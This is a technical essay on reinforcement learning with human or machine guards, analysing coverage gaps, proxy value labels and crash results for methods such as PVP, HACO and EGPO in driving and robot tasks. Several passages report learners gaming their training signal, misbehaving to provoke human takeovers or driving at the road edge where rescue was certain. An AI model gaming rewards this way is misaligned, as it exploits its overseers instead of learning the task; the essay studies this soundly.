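# What learning systems miss when a human guard keeps them out of danger

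## How a human guard shapes what a learning system sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. Errors are harmless in a computer game but can kill on a road, so when researchers let a real car learn this way, they put a person in the driving seat to take the wheel before the car leaves the road. By keeping training safe, that person also determines what the car experiences. If the driver always steps in on time, the car never lands in the ditch, and its training data contains no examples of what happens there.

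*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes training a small electric two-seater to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. When the car left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the attempt, and put the car back in the middle of the lane for the next one. In the better of two versions, the car learned to follow the lane in 11 attempts and about 15 minutes, then covered the whole stretch without a takeover. The safety driver could still step in during that test, which used the same road the car had practised on.

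Here, "learner" means the system in training, which papers call the agent, the novice or the student. The guard, which can override the learner, is a person, a trained program acting as a teacher, or a shield. A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to identify and block unsafe actions. In a takeover, the guard replaces the learner's action with its own.

### States, actions and values

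At each step the learner is in a state s, which for Kendall's car was the camera image plus the current speed and steering angle. The learner picks an action a, here a steering angle and a target speed. The world then moves to the next state s′, and the learner receives a reward r, a single number. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward, so a higher total meant a longer drive before the safety driver stepped in. The learner's policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions.

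An action's reward or penalty may come much later, so the learner also has to score what follows. The value function Q(s, a) does this by giving the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, which Kendall and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. A learner with good estimates of Q can take the action with the highest value.

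It has to estimate those values, and the usual way is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value of one state-action pair by means of the value of the next. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give the standard rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would choose in the next state, and α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the value at the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The bracket equals 6.4, so the estimate moves halfway there, to 5.2. Over many corrections, a bad outcome lowers the value of the action just before it, then the value of the action before that, until a slight drift has a lower value than driving straight.

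The learner stores its past transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s′), in a replay buffer and samples them at random, so it can use each one in many updates. The buffer may also hold transitions that another policy produced. Algorithms that can learn from such data are called off-policy. Guarded training relies on them because the policy that fills the buffer differs from the one engineers later deploy.

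### Two drivers, one record

During training the learner and the guard drive together, and the mixture of the two is the behaviour policy. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write it as follows:

π_b(a | s) = (1 − I(s, μ(s))) · δ(a − μ(s)) + I(s, μ(s)) · π_h(a | s)

The learner proposes the action μ(s), and the switch I is 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. The term δ(a − μ(s)) puts all the probability on the learner's proposal, and π_h is the human's own policy. The learner's action is therefore carried out unless the human intervenes, in which case the human's action replaces it. The deployed policy is the formula with I set to 0 everywhere. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of mixture for a guard that is itself a trained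 policy.

Suppose the learner is close to the verge and proposes to steer right, but the guard steers left. The buffer receives the state, the guard's action and the next state, in which the car is back in its lane. Peng and colleagues also store the learner's proposal. But nobody observed the state, s′, that steering right would have led to. Without it, the update rule can't compute Q(s′, π(s′)), so there is no target to move towards. Peng and colleagues note that nobody can go back and try the action on a real road, because it may be dangerous.

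Researchers have worked around this in different ways. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) oversaw programs learning Atari games. When the guard blocked a proposed action, they penalized the learner for the proposal and let the game continue from the guard's safe action. The learner's data then include a next state for the proposal, but the guard's action produced that state. For example, the data show that steering at the ditch brings a penalty and leads back to the lane. Peng and colleagues instead assign a low value directly to the blocked proposal and a high value to the human's action.

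A value learned with a guard present may also describe how the learner and guard perform together. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training self-driving cars with human takeovers, is motivated by this problem. Because the human keeps taking over, the learned value reflects the combined policy of car and human rather than the car's own, and a car that has come to depend on the human can fail when the human is gone.

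### Coverage

How far the training data contain what the learner will meet alone is a matter of coverage. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from data already collected, measure it by a ratio. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends on a state-action pair, with later steps discounted, and let d_D(s, a) be the share of that pair in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest value of

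d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

over all pairs. In guarded training π is the deployed learner and the data come from the behaviour policy. If the learner alone would spend 2 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 2. If the pair makes up 0.01 per cent of the data, the ratio is 200, and a handful of samples has to stand for a good deal of driving. If the data do not contain the pair at all, the denominator is zero, and Jiang and Xie set the ratio to infinity. (Where the learner never goes either, they set it to zero.)

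If the ratio is finite, giving rare samples more weight can make them represent the deployed policy, but if it is infinite, there are no samples to reweight. Fujimoto and colleagues make this point, and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats it for newer algorithms. The usual error bounds include the coverage coefficient as a factor, so they provide no guarantee when it is infinite.

In the behaviour-policy formula, when the switch is 1, the blocked action has whatever probability the human gives it, which is zero for anything the human would never do. Slides for McGill University's *Lecture 20*, on off-policy learning, state the textbook condition that any action the deployed policy might take must have a nonzero probability under the behaviour policy. A perfect guard deliberately breaks that condition for as long as the learner keeps proposing the blocked action. If the learner has stopped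 proposing it by the time of deployment, the ratio at that state-action pair falls back to zero and the missing data do no harm there.

The coverage gap consists of the states and actions that an unguarded learner could reach but for which the guarded data hold no visit or no usable label. Its size is hard to establish because the numerator of the ratio describes where the learner would go alone, which nobody knows for certain without removing the guard. The ratio can also be too strict a measure. Jiang and Xie show that when values depend on a limited set of features, data that vary along the same features can be enough, even if the ratio is infinite at individual state-action pairs. For example, a car that has learned how value falls with distance from the lane centre might extend that pattern beyond the largest distance it has seen. This works only if the pattern holds, and the edge of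 a road is a likely place for it to fail.

### What a missing value looks like

It is tempting to say that the value of an unvisited pair is undefined. A computer, though, always returns some number.

If the learner keeps its values in a table, the entry for an untried state-action pair stays at its starting number. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that learning from a fixed buffer amounts to learning in an altered world, where every untried action ends the episode and gives that starting number as its reward. Whether this is dangerous depends on the real rewards. With a table that starts at zero, untried actions look poor if all rewards are positive, as with forward speed, because zero is then the lowest possible value. But if ordinary driving gets zero reward and a crash gets a negative one, zero is the highest possible value, so an untried swerve looks as good as faultless driving.

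Every update a neural network makes on visited state-action pairs also shifts its output for unvisited ones, because it doesn't store a separate value for each pair. For an input unlike its training data, it extrapolates. *For SALE* (2023), a paper on how value networks represent actions, calls the resulting number "effectively a guess" in an appendix. If the guard overrode the learner at s′, the update for the previous state still uses Q(s′, π(s′)), the estimated value of an action that nobody carried out there, so any error in that estimate can spread to the previous state.

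Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be on a simulated hopping robot, using DDPG, the algorithm that trained Kendall's car. In one experiment, two learners trained on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the learner was given a million transitions from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions that the expert did not take, because its network extrapolated high values for them. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

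A learner that gathers its own data usually escapes this. It tries the action it has overrated, sees the result and lowers the value. A guarded learner can do this only where the guard leaves it alone. Where the guard steps in, the correction has to come from the takeover. The hopping-robot results show what uncorrected values can do, but those learners could collect no new data at all, which is a harsher condition than guarded training.

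### Unvisited and unlabelled

A state may be missing from the data altogether, or it may be there with no signal of how bad it is. The first kind is unvisited and the second unlabelled, and the difference matters for the remedy, since more labelling does nothing for a state that no one has recorded. For a car trained without a reward, only from takeovers, the cases look like this:

| | With a label | Without a label |
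|---|---|---|
| **Carried out in training** | The guard's steering back into the lane | The learner's drift towards the verge before the guard reacted |
| **Never carried out** | The action that the guard blocked, marked as bad | Everything beyond the verge |

Peng and colleagues treat any driving the human did not interrupt as approved, so the car's drift towards danger just before a takeover goes into the buffer unmarked and gets a value only by propagation from other states. The action the human blocks is marked as one to avoid, but the mark is the same whether the car was heading for a kerb or a pedestrian.

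Labels also become rarer as training succeeds. Kendall and colleagues warned that as a system drives better, the human takes over less often, which weakens the training signal. Saunders and colleagues measured the same effect in the video game Pong, where attempts at forbidden actions fell from about one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000.

### The worry in four premises

The claim that guarding a learner leaves it dangerous when the guard goes home depends on four premises, all of which have to hold.

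1. *The guard removes dangerous states, or their labels, from the training data.* This is true by comparison with free trial and error. By comparison with learning from demonstrations it may be false: Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, who trained a simulated drone to land, argue that a person standing ready to intervene lets the learner into riskier states than a demonstrator would ever show it. Some researchers also count the removal as a gain. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) credits human takeovers with ruling out "dispensable" states, which they are if the learner never gets there alone.

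2. *The data then do not fix the values in those places.* Saunders and colleagues hold that a learner without a model of its world or other prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it "or a similar action". A good deal hangs on "similar". A label on a blocked action, or a near miss that resembles the real thing, may pin the value down well enough.

3. *The learner can reach those states once the guard is gone.* Xue and colleagues warn that a large mismatch between the states that the mixture visits and those that the learner visits can ruin training. There is some direct evidence of reach in Pong, where Saunders and colleagues forbade the bottom strip of the screen. Their trained learner still tried to enter it about once in 80 episodes. That learner had received a penalty for every blocked attempt, however, and the attempts stopped when the experimenters froze its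 learning and removed the randomness from its choices. They blamed forgetting, which is a different fault from never having had the data.

4. *Errors there cost the most.* A guard intervenes where it expects harm, so the holes in the data should lie where mistakes are expensive. People also take over for lesser reasons, such as a car that dawdles, and then little is at stake. The direction of the error matters as well. A value that is too low only keeps the car away from a place it has no need to visit, whereas one that is too high can lead it there, because the learner picks the action with the highest value it can find.

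## Proxy Value Propagation: values learned only from human takeovers

Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP, trains a learner without any reward. Peng and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 and tested it mainly on simulated driving. Later work has applied it to a real vehicle on a campus and to mobile robots. The learner finds out about good and bad driving only from the moments when a person takes the controls. If a guard leaves gaps in what a learner values, they should be easiest to see here, because there is no reward signal to make up for them.

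### From takeover to value

A person watches the car drive and can hold down a button to take over. While the learner drives, PVP stores each step in a "novice buffer" as (s, a_n, s′), where s is the current state, a_n is the learner's action and s′ is the next state. While the person drives, the learner keeps proposing actions, but the car doesn't carry them out. PVP stores these steps in a "human buffer" as (s, a_n, a_h, s′), where a_h is the human's action, which leads to s′.

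The human buffer supplies the labels. PVP pushes the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the blocked proposal towards −1 by reducing the following loss, averaged over the buffer:

J_PV = [Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

Suppose the network gives the human's action a value of 0.2 and the learner's proposal a value of 0.4. The loss is 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6. Training reduces the loss by raising the value of the human's action and lowering the value of the proposal, so a learner that picks the highest-valued action soon picks what the human did.

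Most driving happens outside takeovers. In the main experiment the human drove for 37 per cent of the steps, and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V for only about 6 per cent. For everything else PVP relies on the temporal-difference rule with the reward struck out, averaged over both buffers:

J_TD = [Q(s, a) − γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)]²

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and Q̂ is a slowly changing copy of the network that keeps the target steady. A network that returned zero everywhere would make J_TD zero, so this loss can't distinguish good actions from bad by itself and only spreads the labels to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99, an action one step before a state worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action 100 steps before it, or ten seconds of driving in the simulator, gets about 0.37.

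PVP trains the value network on the sum of the two losses, J_PV + J_TD, and trains the policy to choose the action with the highest value. Peng and colleagues added this to two standard algorithms, TD3 for steering and pedals and DQN for games with only a few actions, and left both algorithms mostly unchanged.

As the learner improves, takeovers become rare, and a random sample from a shared buffer would contain hardly any. PVP instead draws half of every training batch from the human's buffer and half from the learner's. In the Grand Theft Auto experiment, which had about 1,200 human steps and 18,800 of the learner's own, each human step was sampled about 16 times as often as a learner's step. Peng and colleagues introduced this balanced sampling after seeing cars lose the ability to pull away from a standstill. The human had demonstrated this many times, but each demonstration was brief.

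Proxy Value Propagation also omits the random noise that similar algorithms normally add to a learner's actions, because human supervisors found a jittery car exhausting. This makes the guard's job easier, but the learner explores less because it tries only the action it already rates highest.

### Why the blocked action gets a label and not a reward

Proxy Value Propagation uses a label to set the value of a blocked action, Q(s, a_n), directly. Giving a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for blocked ones, with the learning rule unchanged, would be simpler. Peng and colleagues rule out the −1 because a blocked action has no recorded next state, and nobody can safely carry it out to get one. The label doesn't need a next state, but it is a fixed number, so it doesn't reflect what would have happened after the action.

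Giving the human's action a reward of +1 is possible, since its next state is recorded, and a preliminary experiment tested this. The learner failed to learn anything useful, however much the human helped. Every step under human control earned a reward of +1, so the learner did best by misbehaving until the human took over. A learner that kept the human in control forever would collect 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ..., or 100 in total, while one that drove well alone would collect nothing. PVP's labels don't accumulate like this, because each one pulls a value towards 1 and no further. PVP also labels the misbehaviour itself −1.

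*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* introduced PVP's predecessor, HACO, which had the same problem. HACO also learns a proxy value function from takeovers. It widens the gap between the values of the human's action and the blocked one without fixing either value, and it encourages the learner to vary its actions where the human permits. Its designers feared that a learner would exploit the human, so they added a separate value function for a takeover penalty. The penalty depends on the angle between the learner's action and the human's, and ranges from 0 if they point the same way to 2 if they are opposite. HACO applies it only at the first step of a takeover. When the designers removed the penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, where the human had always rescued it, and it completed none of its test drives. PVP has no separate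 penalty, so its labels have to discourage the learner from relying on takeovers.

### A road with three positions

A small example shows how much the labels can achieve. The example and its arithmetic do not come from Peng and colleagues. A car can be at the lane centre (position 0), the lane edge (1) or the verge (2). The human leaves it alone at the centre and always turns it back at the edge, so it never reaches the verge. The discount factor is 0.99, and the two losses have equal weight.

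Let x be the value of turning back at the edge. The label pulls x towards 1, and the temporal-difference loss pulls it towards 0.99 times the best value at the centre. With equal weights x settles halfway. The best value at the centre turns out to belong to moving out to the edge, which is worth 0.99x. So

x = ½ · (1 + 0.99² · x), which gives x = 1 / (2 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.980

| Position | Action | Source of the value | Value |
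|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Steer outward | The −1 label | −1 |
| Edge | Turn back | The +1 label and propagation | 0.980 |
| Centre | Move to the edge | Propagation | 0.971 |
| Centre | Stay | Propagation | 0.961 |

The proxy values do not mark the approach to danger as bad, and moving to the edge even gets a slightly higher value than staying in the middle. This order does not depend on weighting the two losses equally. If the temporal-difference loss counts ten times as much as the labels, the three positive values become 0.834, 0.826 and 0.817. The cause is the maximum in J_TD. Every state where the human took over has both a +1 and a −1 label, and only the higher value propagates to earlier states.

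Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Q-OIL*, which presents a method for robot arms. The method adds a bonus to the steps in which a human has taken over. They argue that if a single value network learned from that bonus and also supplied the next-state values, the bonus would spread to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that triggered the takeover.

The lane example overstates the danger in two respects. Ordinary network error can exceed a difference of 0.01. Also, the driving version uses TD3, which takes the value of the policy's own next action instead of the maximum. As long as the policy would still steer outward at the edge, moving there is worth 0.99 × (−1), or −0.99, so the approach looks bad. It no longer does once the learner has learned to turn back by itself.

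Up to a point it should disappear, since the edge is less dangerous for a car that reliably turns back. But the values leave out the margin for error. Suppose that turning back fails once in a thousand attempts, say on a patch of ice, and that landing on the verge does 100 units of harm on the same scale. Each visit to the edge then has an expected harm of 0.1, ten times the 0.01 by which going there scores higher under the proxy.

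### What the labels imply beyond the edge

Nobody has driven on the verge in this example, so any value there is extrapolation. The simplest formula that fits both labels at the edge is

Q = −(position × steering)

where steering is −1 for fully back, 0 for straight on and +1 for fully outward. At position 1 it gives +1 for turning back and −1 for steering outward, as the labels demand. At position 2 it gives +2 for full steering back, +1 for half steering, 0 for straight on and −2 for outward. On dry ground that ranking is right, and the learner would handle a place it had never visited. On wet grass, hard steering can put the car into a skid, and the driver should ease it back. The formula still ranks the hardest steering highest.

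Other formulas fit the same labels. For example, Q = steering × (2 × position − 3) also gives +1 and −1 at the edge, but at the verge it gives the highest value to steering further out. Nobody would expect a network to learn that formula, but the data don't rule it out. Whether the learner can handle the verge depends on how the network generalises and on whether the verge behaves like the edge.

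The −2 for steering outward at the verge is lower than the −1 at the edge only because of the shape of the formula. The label itself is the same size however serious the danger. This does no harm while some other option has a high value, but if the learner can only hit a traffic cone or an oncoming car, and both carry a −1, it has no reason to choose the cone. HACO's cost varies with how far the learner's action differs from the human's, so accelerating when the human brakes gets the same cost on an empty road as behind a stationary lorry.

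A −1 means that the learner proposed the action while the human was driving, and the action itself may not have been bad. If the learner proposes exactly what the human is doing, the published loss pulls that action towards both +1 and −1, and its value settles at 0. Something similar happens when the human is inconsistent. On the code page, metadriverse's *pvp*, the advice for failed runs in MiniGrid, a simple game of rooms and doors, is that the human should always behave in the same way. The demonstrator there always circled the room anticlockwise until he reached the door. If he had gone left on one visit and right on the next while the learner proposed the opposite each time, the values of both moves would have averaged out at 0.

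People also react late. The HACO paper notes that the learner may already be correcting its mistake by the time the human takes over, so the penalty falls on the right action. When HACO used a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, whatever the learner had proposed, the car learned to stay at its starting point.

In *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots from takeovers, the placing of the penalty made a similar difference. On a task of wiping a whiteboard, the robot succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts when the penalty came after the first phase of the takeover, in which the operator is still adapting to the robot's position. With the penalty at the very start of the takeover, success fell to 50 per cent. Those first awkward movements then counted as part of the recovery, and the method spread misleadingly high values through them. (The method's default, which also looks fewer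 steps ahead, reached 80 per cent.)

### Crashes without labels

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often unwanted actions occur in training. If κ is the rate at which the human lets an unwanted action through, ε the rate at which the human's own actions are unwanted, and ψ the share of steps under human control, then the discounted total is at most

(κ + ε · ψ) / (1 − γ)

This applies to the learner and the human together, so information about the learner alone has to come from unguarded tests.

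The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road layouts with heavy traffic and obstacles. The learner trained on 50 scenes, with a human at a keyboard for about an hour, and then drove alone in 50 others. It was compared with conventional reinforcement learning algorithms, including TD3 and SAC, another standard algorithm. These had no guard, but received a reward for progress and a penalty for every crash. The comparison also included behaviour cloning, which copies recorded human driving, and two methods that copy the human's actions during takeovers, HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). IWR gives takeovers extra weight. The crash rates in the fourth column were calculated by dividing the paper's totals.

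| Method | Training steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 training steps | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 76.8 | 1.9 | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| PVP with reward added | 40,000 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 1.645 | 0.139 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 | 1.457 | 0.465 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 1.979 | 0.045 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 recorded | none of its own | n/a | 2.171 | 0.073 |
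| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Human driver | 30,000 recorded | 39 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

PVP reached its destination more often than any other trained system. It also crashed almost twice as often per test episode as TD3 and more than twice as often as the human.

Crashes were about as common in PVP's training data as in TD3's, at about 1.9 and 1.7 per 1,000 steps (fourth column). This is evidence against the explanation that the human kept crashes out of PVP's experience. The total was lower with the human, 77 crashes instead of 1,740, but mainly because training ended so much sooner. The crashes in PVP's data had no label, since PVP never receives the simulator's crash signal. If the learner crashed before the human reacted, the crash went into the novice buffer as driving that the human had not objected to.

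If the crash came during a takeover, the human's action got +1. This probably happened quite often. The human crashed about 1.3 times per 1,000 steps when driving alone, and at that rate would have crashed about 19 times in the roughly 14,600 steps they drove during PVP's training. An episode ends both when the car leaves the road and when it arrives, and PVP has no reward to distinguish the two.

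So in MetaDrive the gap is mostly unlabelled states, and a guard who let the learner crash more often would not close it, though labelling failures might. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a system for training real robots, the proxy value function gives the steps of a successful attempt values that rise from 0 to 1, and gives every step of a failed attempt 0 and a large negative return. A crash would count against the learner there, but a light bump and a serious collision would still be labelled the same way.

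Comparing PVP with TD3, the algorithm its driving version is built on, doesn't establish whether the missing labels caused the extra crashes. TD3 had 1,740 penalised crashes to learn from, while PVP had 77 unpenalised ones, and TD3 crashed half as often in the test. But TD3 also had 25 times as much data, which could explain the difference by itself. Peng and colleagues repeated the conventional methods five times and the human-guided ones less often, and they reported each run's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. SAC's 0.73 has a standard deviation of 1.18 across repeats. The simulator also counts a crash for every time step of contact, so a car that scrapes along a kerb for half a second records five.

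The greater distance PVP drove explains only a little of why it crashed more than TD3. Its test return, which mostly counts metres driven, was 354 against 318 for TD3, and its crashes per unit of return were still about 1.7 times as high.

A fairer test would add labels for crashes and change nothing else. Peng and colleagues came closest when they gave PVP the simulator's reward, which penalises collisions. That reward also favours speed and progress, so the run can't isolate the effect of penalising crashes. Crashes fell from 0.898 to 0.767 per test episode, as one would expect if the labels mattered, but the drop is smaller than PVP's own standard deviation of 0.15, and they list no spread for the run with reward. Success also fell, to 0.755. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may not match what the human wants.

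Their results for different control devices contain a more suggestive pattern:

| Device | Training crashes with PVP | Crashes per test episode with PVP | Training crashes with HACO | Crashes per test episode with HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 12 | 1.543 | 42 | 1.453 |
| Gamepad | 21 | 1.31 | 55 | 1.97 |
| Keyboard | 76 | 0.898 | 130 | 1.645 |

Across the three control devices, PVP learners that crashed less in training crashed more in the test, as we would expect if a guard keeps a learner from learning about danger. But three devices are very few, and the humans also took over for different shares of the time, from 19 per cent with the gamepad to 37 per cent with the keyboard. HACO shows no such pattern. It is also hard to see how the keyboard learner could have learned anything from unlabelled crashes, unless the close calls around them led the human to take over more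 often in the places that mattered.

HACO's results differed widely between two experiments that used the same simulator and a steering wheel. Its designers reported a success rate of 0.83 and 0.79 crashes per test episode after 30,000 steps. Peng and colleagues, three of whom had designed HACO, got a success rate of 0.355 and 1.453 crashes after 40,000. They attributed HACO's weak gamepad results to people pushing the stick to its limits, but that can't explain the weak results with the wheel. Results that depend on a person's reactions can evidently vary a great deal from one experiment to the next, so all of these numbers deserve caution, including those from single runs with PVP.

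### Propagation and pessimism

Spreading the labels makes the lane edge attractive in the example above, but the learner drives much worse without it. When Peng and colleagues switched off the temporal-difference term, which spreads the labels, success in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220 and crashes rose from 0.898 to 1.277 per test episode. Without that term, only the steps under human control have a target, and the learner has to estimate the value of the steps in between without one.

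Teegavarapu and colleagues still propagate values, but they train two value networks to keep the bonus for takeovers out of the propagation. One network learns from the task reward alone and supplies all the next-state values, so the bonus never moves back to the steps before a takeover. The other adds the bonus and guides the policy. The bonus also fades as the robot improves, because takeovers become rare and past steps are sampled uniformly. This approach would not carry over directly to PVP, which has no task reward for a separate network to learn from and uses balanced sampling to stop the labels from fading.

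PVP does contain some pessimism about bad actions, and its form matters. Conservative Q-learning, a method designed for learning from fixed data, lowers the values of actions that the data do not support and raises those that they do. Peng and colleagues multiplied out their label loss to show the connection:

J_PV = Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2 · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)]

The last term is the conservative one. On its own it has no minimum, so training can keep raising the value of the human's action and lowering the value of the blocked one indefinitely. The squared terms prevent this, and the total is smallest when the human's action has a value of +1 and the blocked action has a value of −1.

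They tested the difference in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the learner sees a bird's-eye image and is trained and tested in the same town. With the conservative term alone, the success rate was 0.266, compared with 0.73 for PVP, and the car covered 62 per cent of its route instead of 92. The values had grown so large that the human's actions and the learner's were hard to tell apart, and the learner quickly picked up the human's most extreme movements.

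This result comes from single runs of one pessimistic method, in a system without rewards to anchor its values, so it isn't evidence against pessimism as a general remedy. PVP's own caution lowers the value of an action only where the learner proposed it while the human was driving. A swerve that the learner has never proposed gets no label of −1, and neither does any action on the verge.

The other CARLA tests show how much PVP depends on the learner's own driving as well as the human's. Success was 0.33 without the novice buffer, which holds the steps that the human allowed, and also 0.33 without balanced sampling. With random variation in the learner's actions, which would have widened its coverage, success was 0.20 and the human had to drive almost twice as many steps. The supervisors reported that the car oscillated and that they struggled to respond when it suddenly headed for the side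 of the road.

### What takeovers add to demonstrations

A defender of guarded training can reply that TD3 is the wrong comparison, because nobody would let a real car crash 1,740 times. Without free trial and error, the practical alternative is to record people driving well and copy them, and takeovers give the learner wider experience than that.

Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings hardly show how to get out of it. The human in MetaDrive reached the destination in 97 per cent of the recorded drives. A car that copies such recordings will sooner or later drift slightly off the human's line into states the recordings don't contain, and its errors then compound. In a takeover, the human starts from where the learner has gone wrong and shows the way back. HACO's designers make this argument and add that takeovers connect the states the learner visits to those the human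 visits, whereas recordings may leave a gap between them.

PVP outperformed behaviour cloning in driving experiments. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 7 per cent of test drives after 30,000 steps of human driving, while PVP succeeded in 86 per cent with about half as many human steps. In CARLA, cloning succeeded in 20 per cent of drives with 5,000 human steps, and PVP in 73 per cent with 6,600. Outside driving, Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, found that a mixture of demonstrations and takeovers taught simulated drones faster, and from less data, than conventional supervised learning.

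Recovery data can't be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger had it too and succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of test drives in MetaDrive, even with 39,000 human steps, far more than PVP used. IWR reached 46.5 per cent by giving the takeovers more weight. Neither method marks the blocked action as bad, and HG-DAgger also discards the learner's own driving. The number of separate rescues seems to matter as well. When the human supervising HACO took over rarely and drove for a long stretch each time, the success rate was 39.7 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the main experiment.

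The timing of human takeovers determines how close to danger the recovery data get, and danger is only one reason people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. The value of the robot's current action hardly differed between moments when people stepped in and moments when they did not. Instead, people took over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. Their corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations from similar people, and the trained robot often chose a better action than its supervisor had. PVP labels every such correction +1, which treats it as ideal. Peng and colleagues state as a limitation that PVP assumes the human always demonstrates the desired action. Drivers may well time their takeovers differently, because a car heading for a wall is a more serious problem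 than a stuck robot arm.

The learner also picks up the human's habits. People usually rescue a car by slowing down, and the HACO paper reports that its cars drove timidly and gave way too often at junctions. This is mostly an error on the safe side, and we should expect a guard's caution to produce it.

An alert guard also limits the recovery data by stepping in early. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) observe in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that the states in which people do this differ substantially from the ones the learner would reach alone. If a driver always corrects the car a metre from the verge, the data contain no recoveries from the verge itself. To address this, they predict where the learner's action would have led over the next few steps and treat the human's action as better than the learner's in each of those predicted states.

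The verge then has a label although no car has been there, but the label is copied from the human's response at the edge. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learner can fall short of the human, and one of its terms is the mismatch between the copied action and what the human would do in the predicted state. Predicting only a few steps ahead misses much of the danger, but many steps ahead, the copied action may no longer be what a person would do. For example, the label would still be full steering back even on wet grass.

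## Machine teachers as guards: what the theory promises

Experiments with human guards are hard to repeat, as HACO's uneven results showed. Guarded policy optimisation replaces the human with a trained policy, called the teacher. The teacher takes over from the learner according to a fixed rule, so researchers can prove theorems about the outcome. Most of these theorems are about the teacher and the learner driving together. The few that cover the learner driving alone hold only under demanding conditions.

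### A guard that rejects unlikely actions

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, built a guard of this kind for the MetaDrive simulator. They first trained the teacher by trial and error, with a doubled penalty for crashes. The teacher's policy π_t gives every possible action a probability, and the learner's proposal a goes ahead in state s if

π_t(a | s) ≥ η

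Otherwise the teacher acts. With η = 0 there is no guard, and with η = 1 the teacher drives all the time. Performance fell as the researchers raised η above 0.05.

In this method, EGPO for short, the learner's reward covers progress along the road and arrival at the destination, with no penalty for crashing. The learner finds out about danger from takeovers, for which it pays a charge. It maximises

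total reward − λ · (steps driven by the teacher − C)

Here C is the limit on teacher driving, 20 steps per episode, and λ is the penalty for each step. A controller raises the penalty when the teacher drives more than the limit and lowers it when the teacher drives less. A separate value network predicts how much teacher driving will follow each action, so the penalty also applies to earlier actions that lead towards a takeover. PVP has no equivalent, and in the lane example only its +1 labels spread back to earlier steps. Without the penalty, EGPO's learner drove straight at the edge of the road, as HACO's had, and completed no test drives.

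The safety theorem assumes that in every state the teacher's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps in guarded training is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ)]

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the teacher tolerates in any state. Take ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1. The bound is 12, whereas the teacher driving alone would have at most 0.1. The proof also needs the learner's probability density never to exceed 1. Probabilities of separate actions can't exceed 1, but a density over steering angles can, and a learner could concentrate on a narrow band of unsafe steering that the teacher happens to tolerate.

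Even a tight version of this bound would apply only to the car with its guard. Peng and colleagues tested the learner without the guard on 50 road layouts that it had not seen in training. The safety cost in the table goes up by one for each collision.

| Driver | Safety cost per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| EGPO without the task reward | 0.43 | 0.79 |
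| EGPO with a rule-based guard | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| SAC with a crash penalty | 8.68 | 0.68 |
| PPO with a limit on crashes | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Conservative Q-learning from the teacher's driving | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Behaviour cloning from the teacher's driving | 0.13 | 0.57 |

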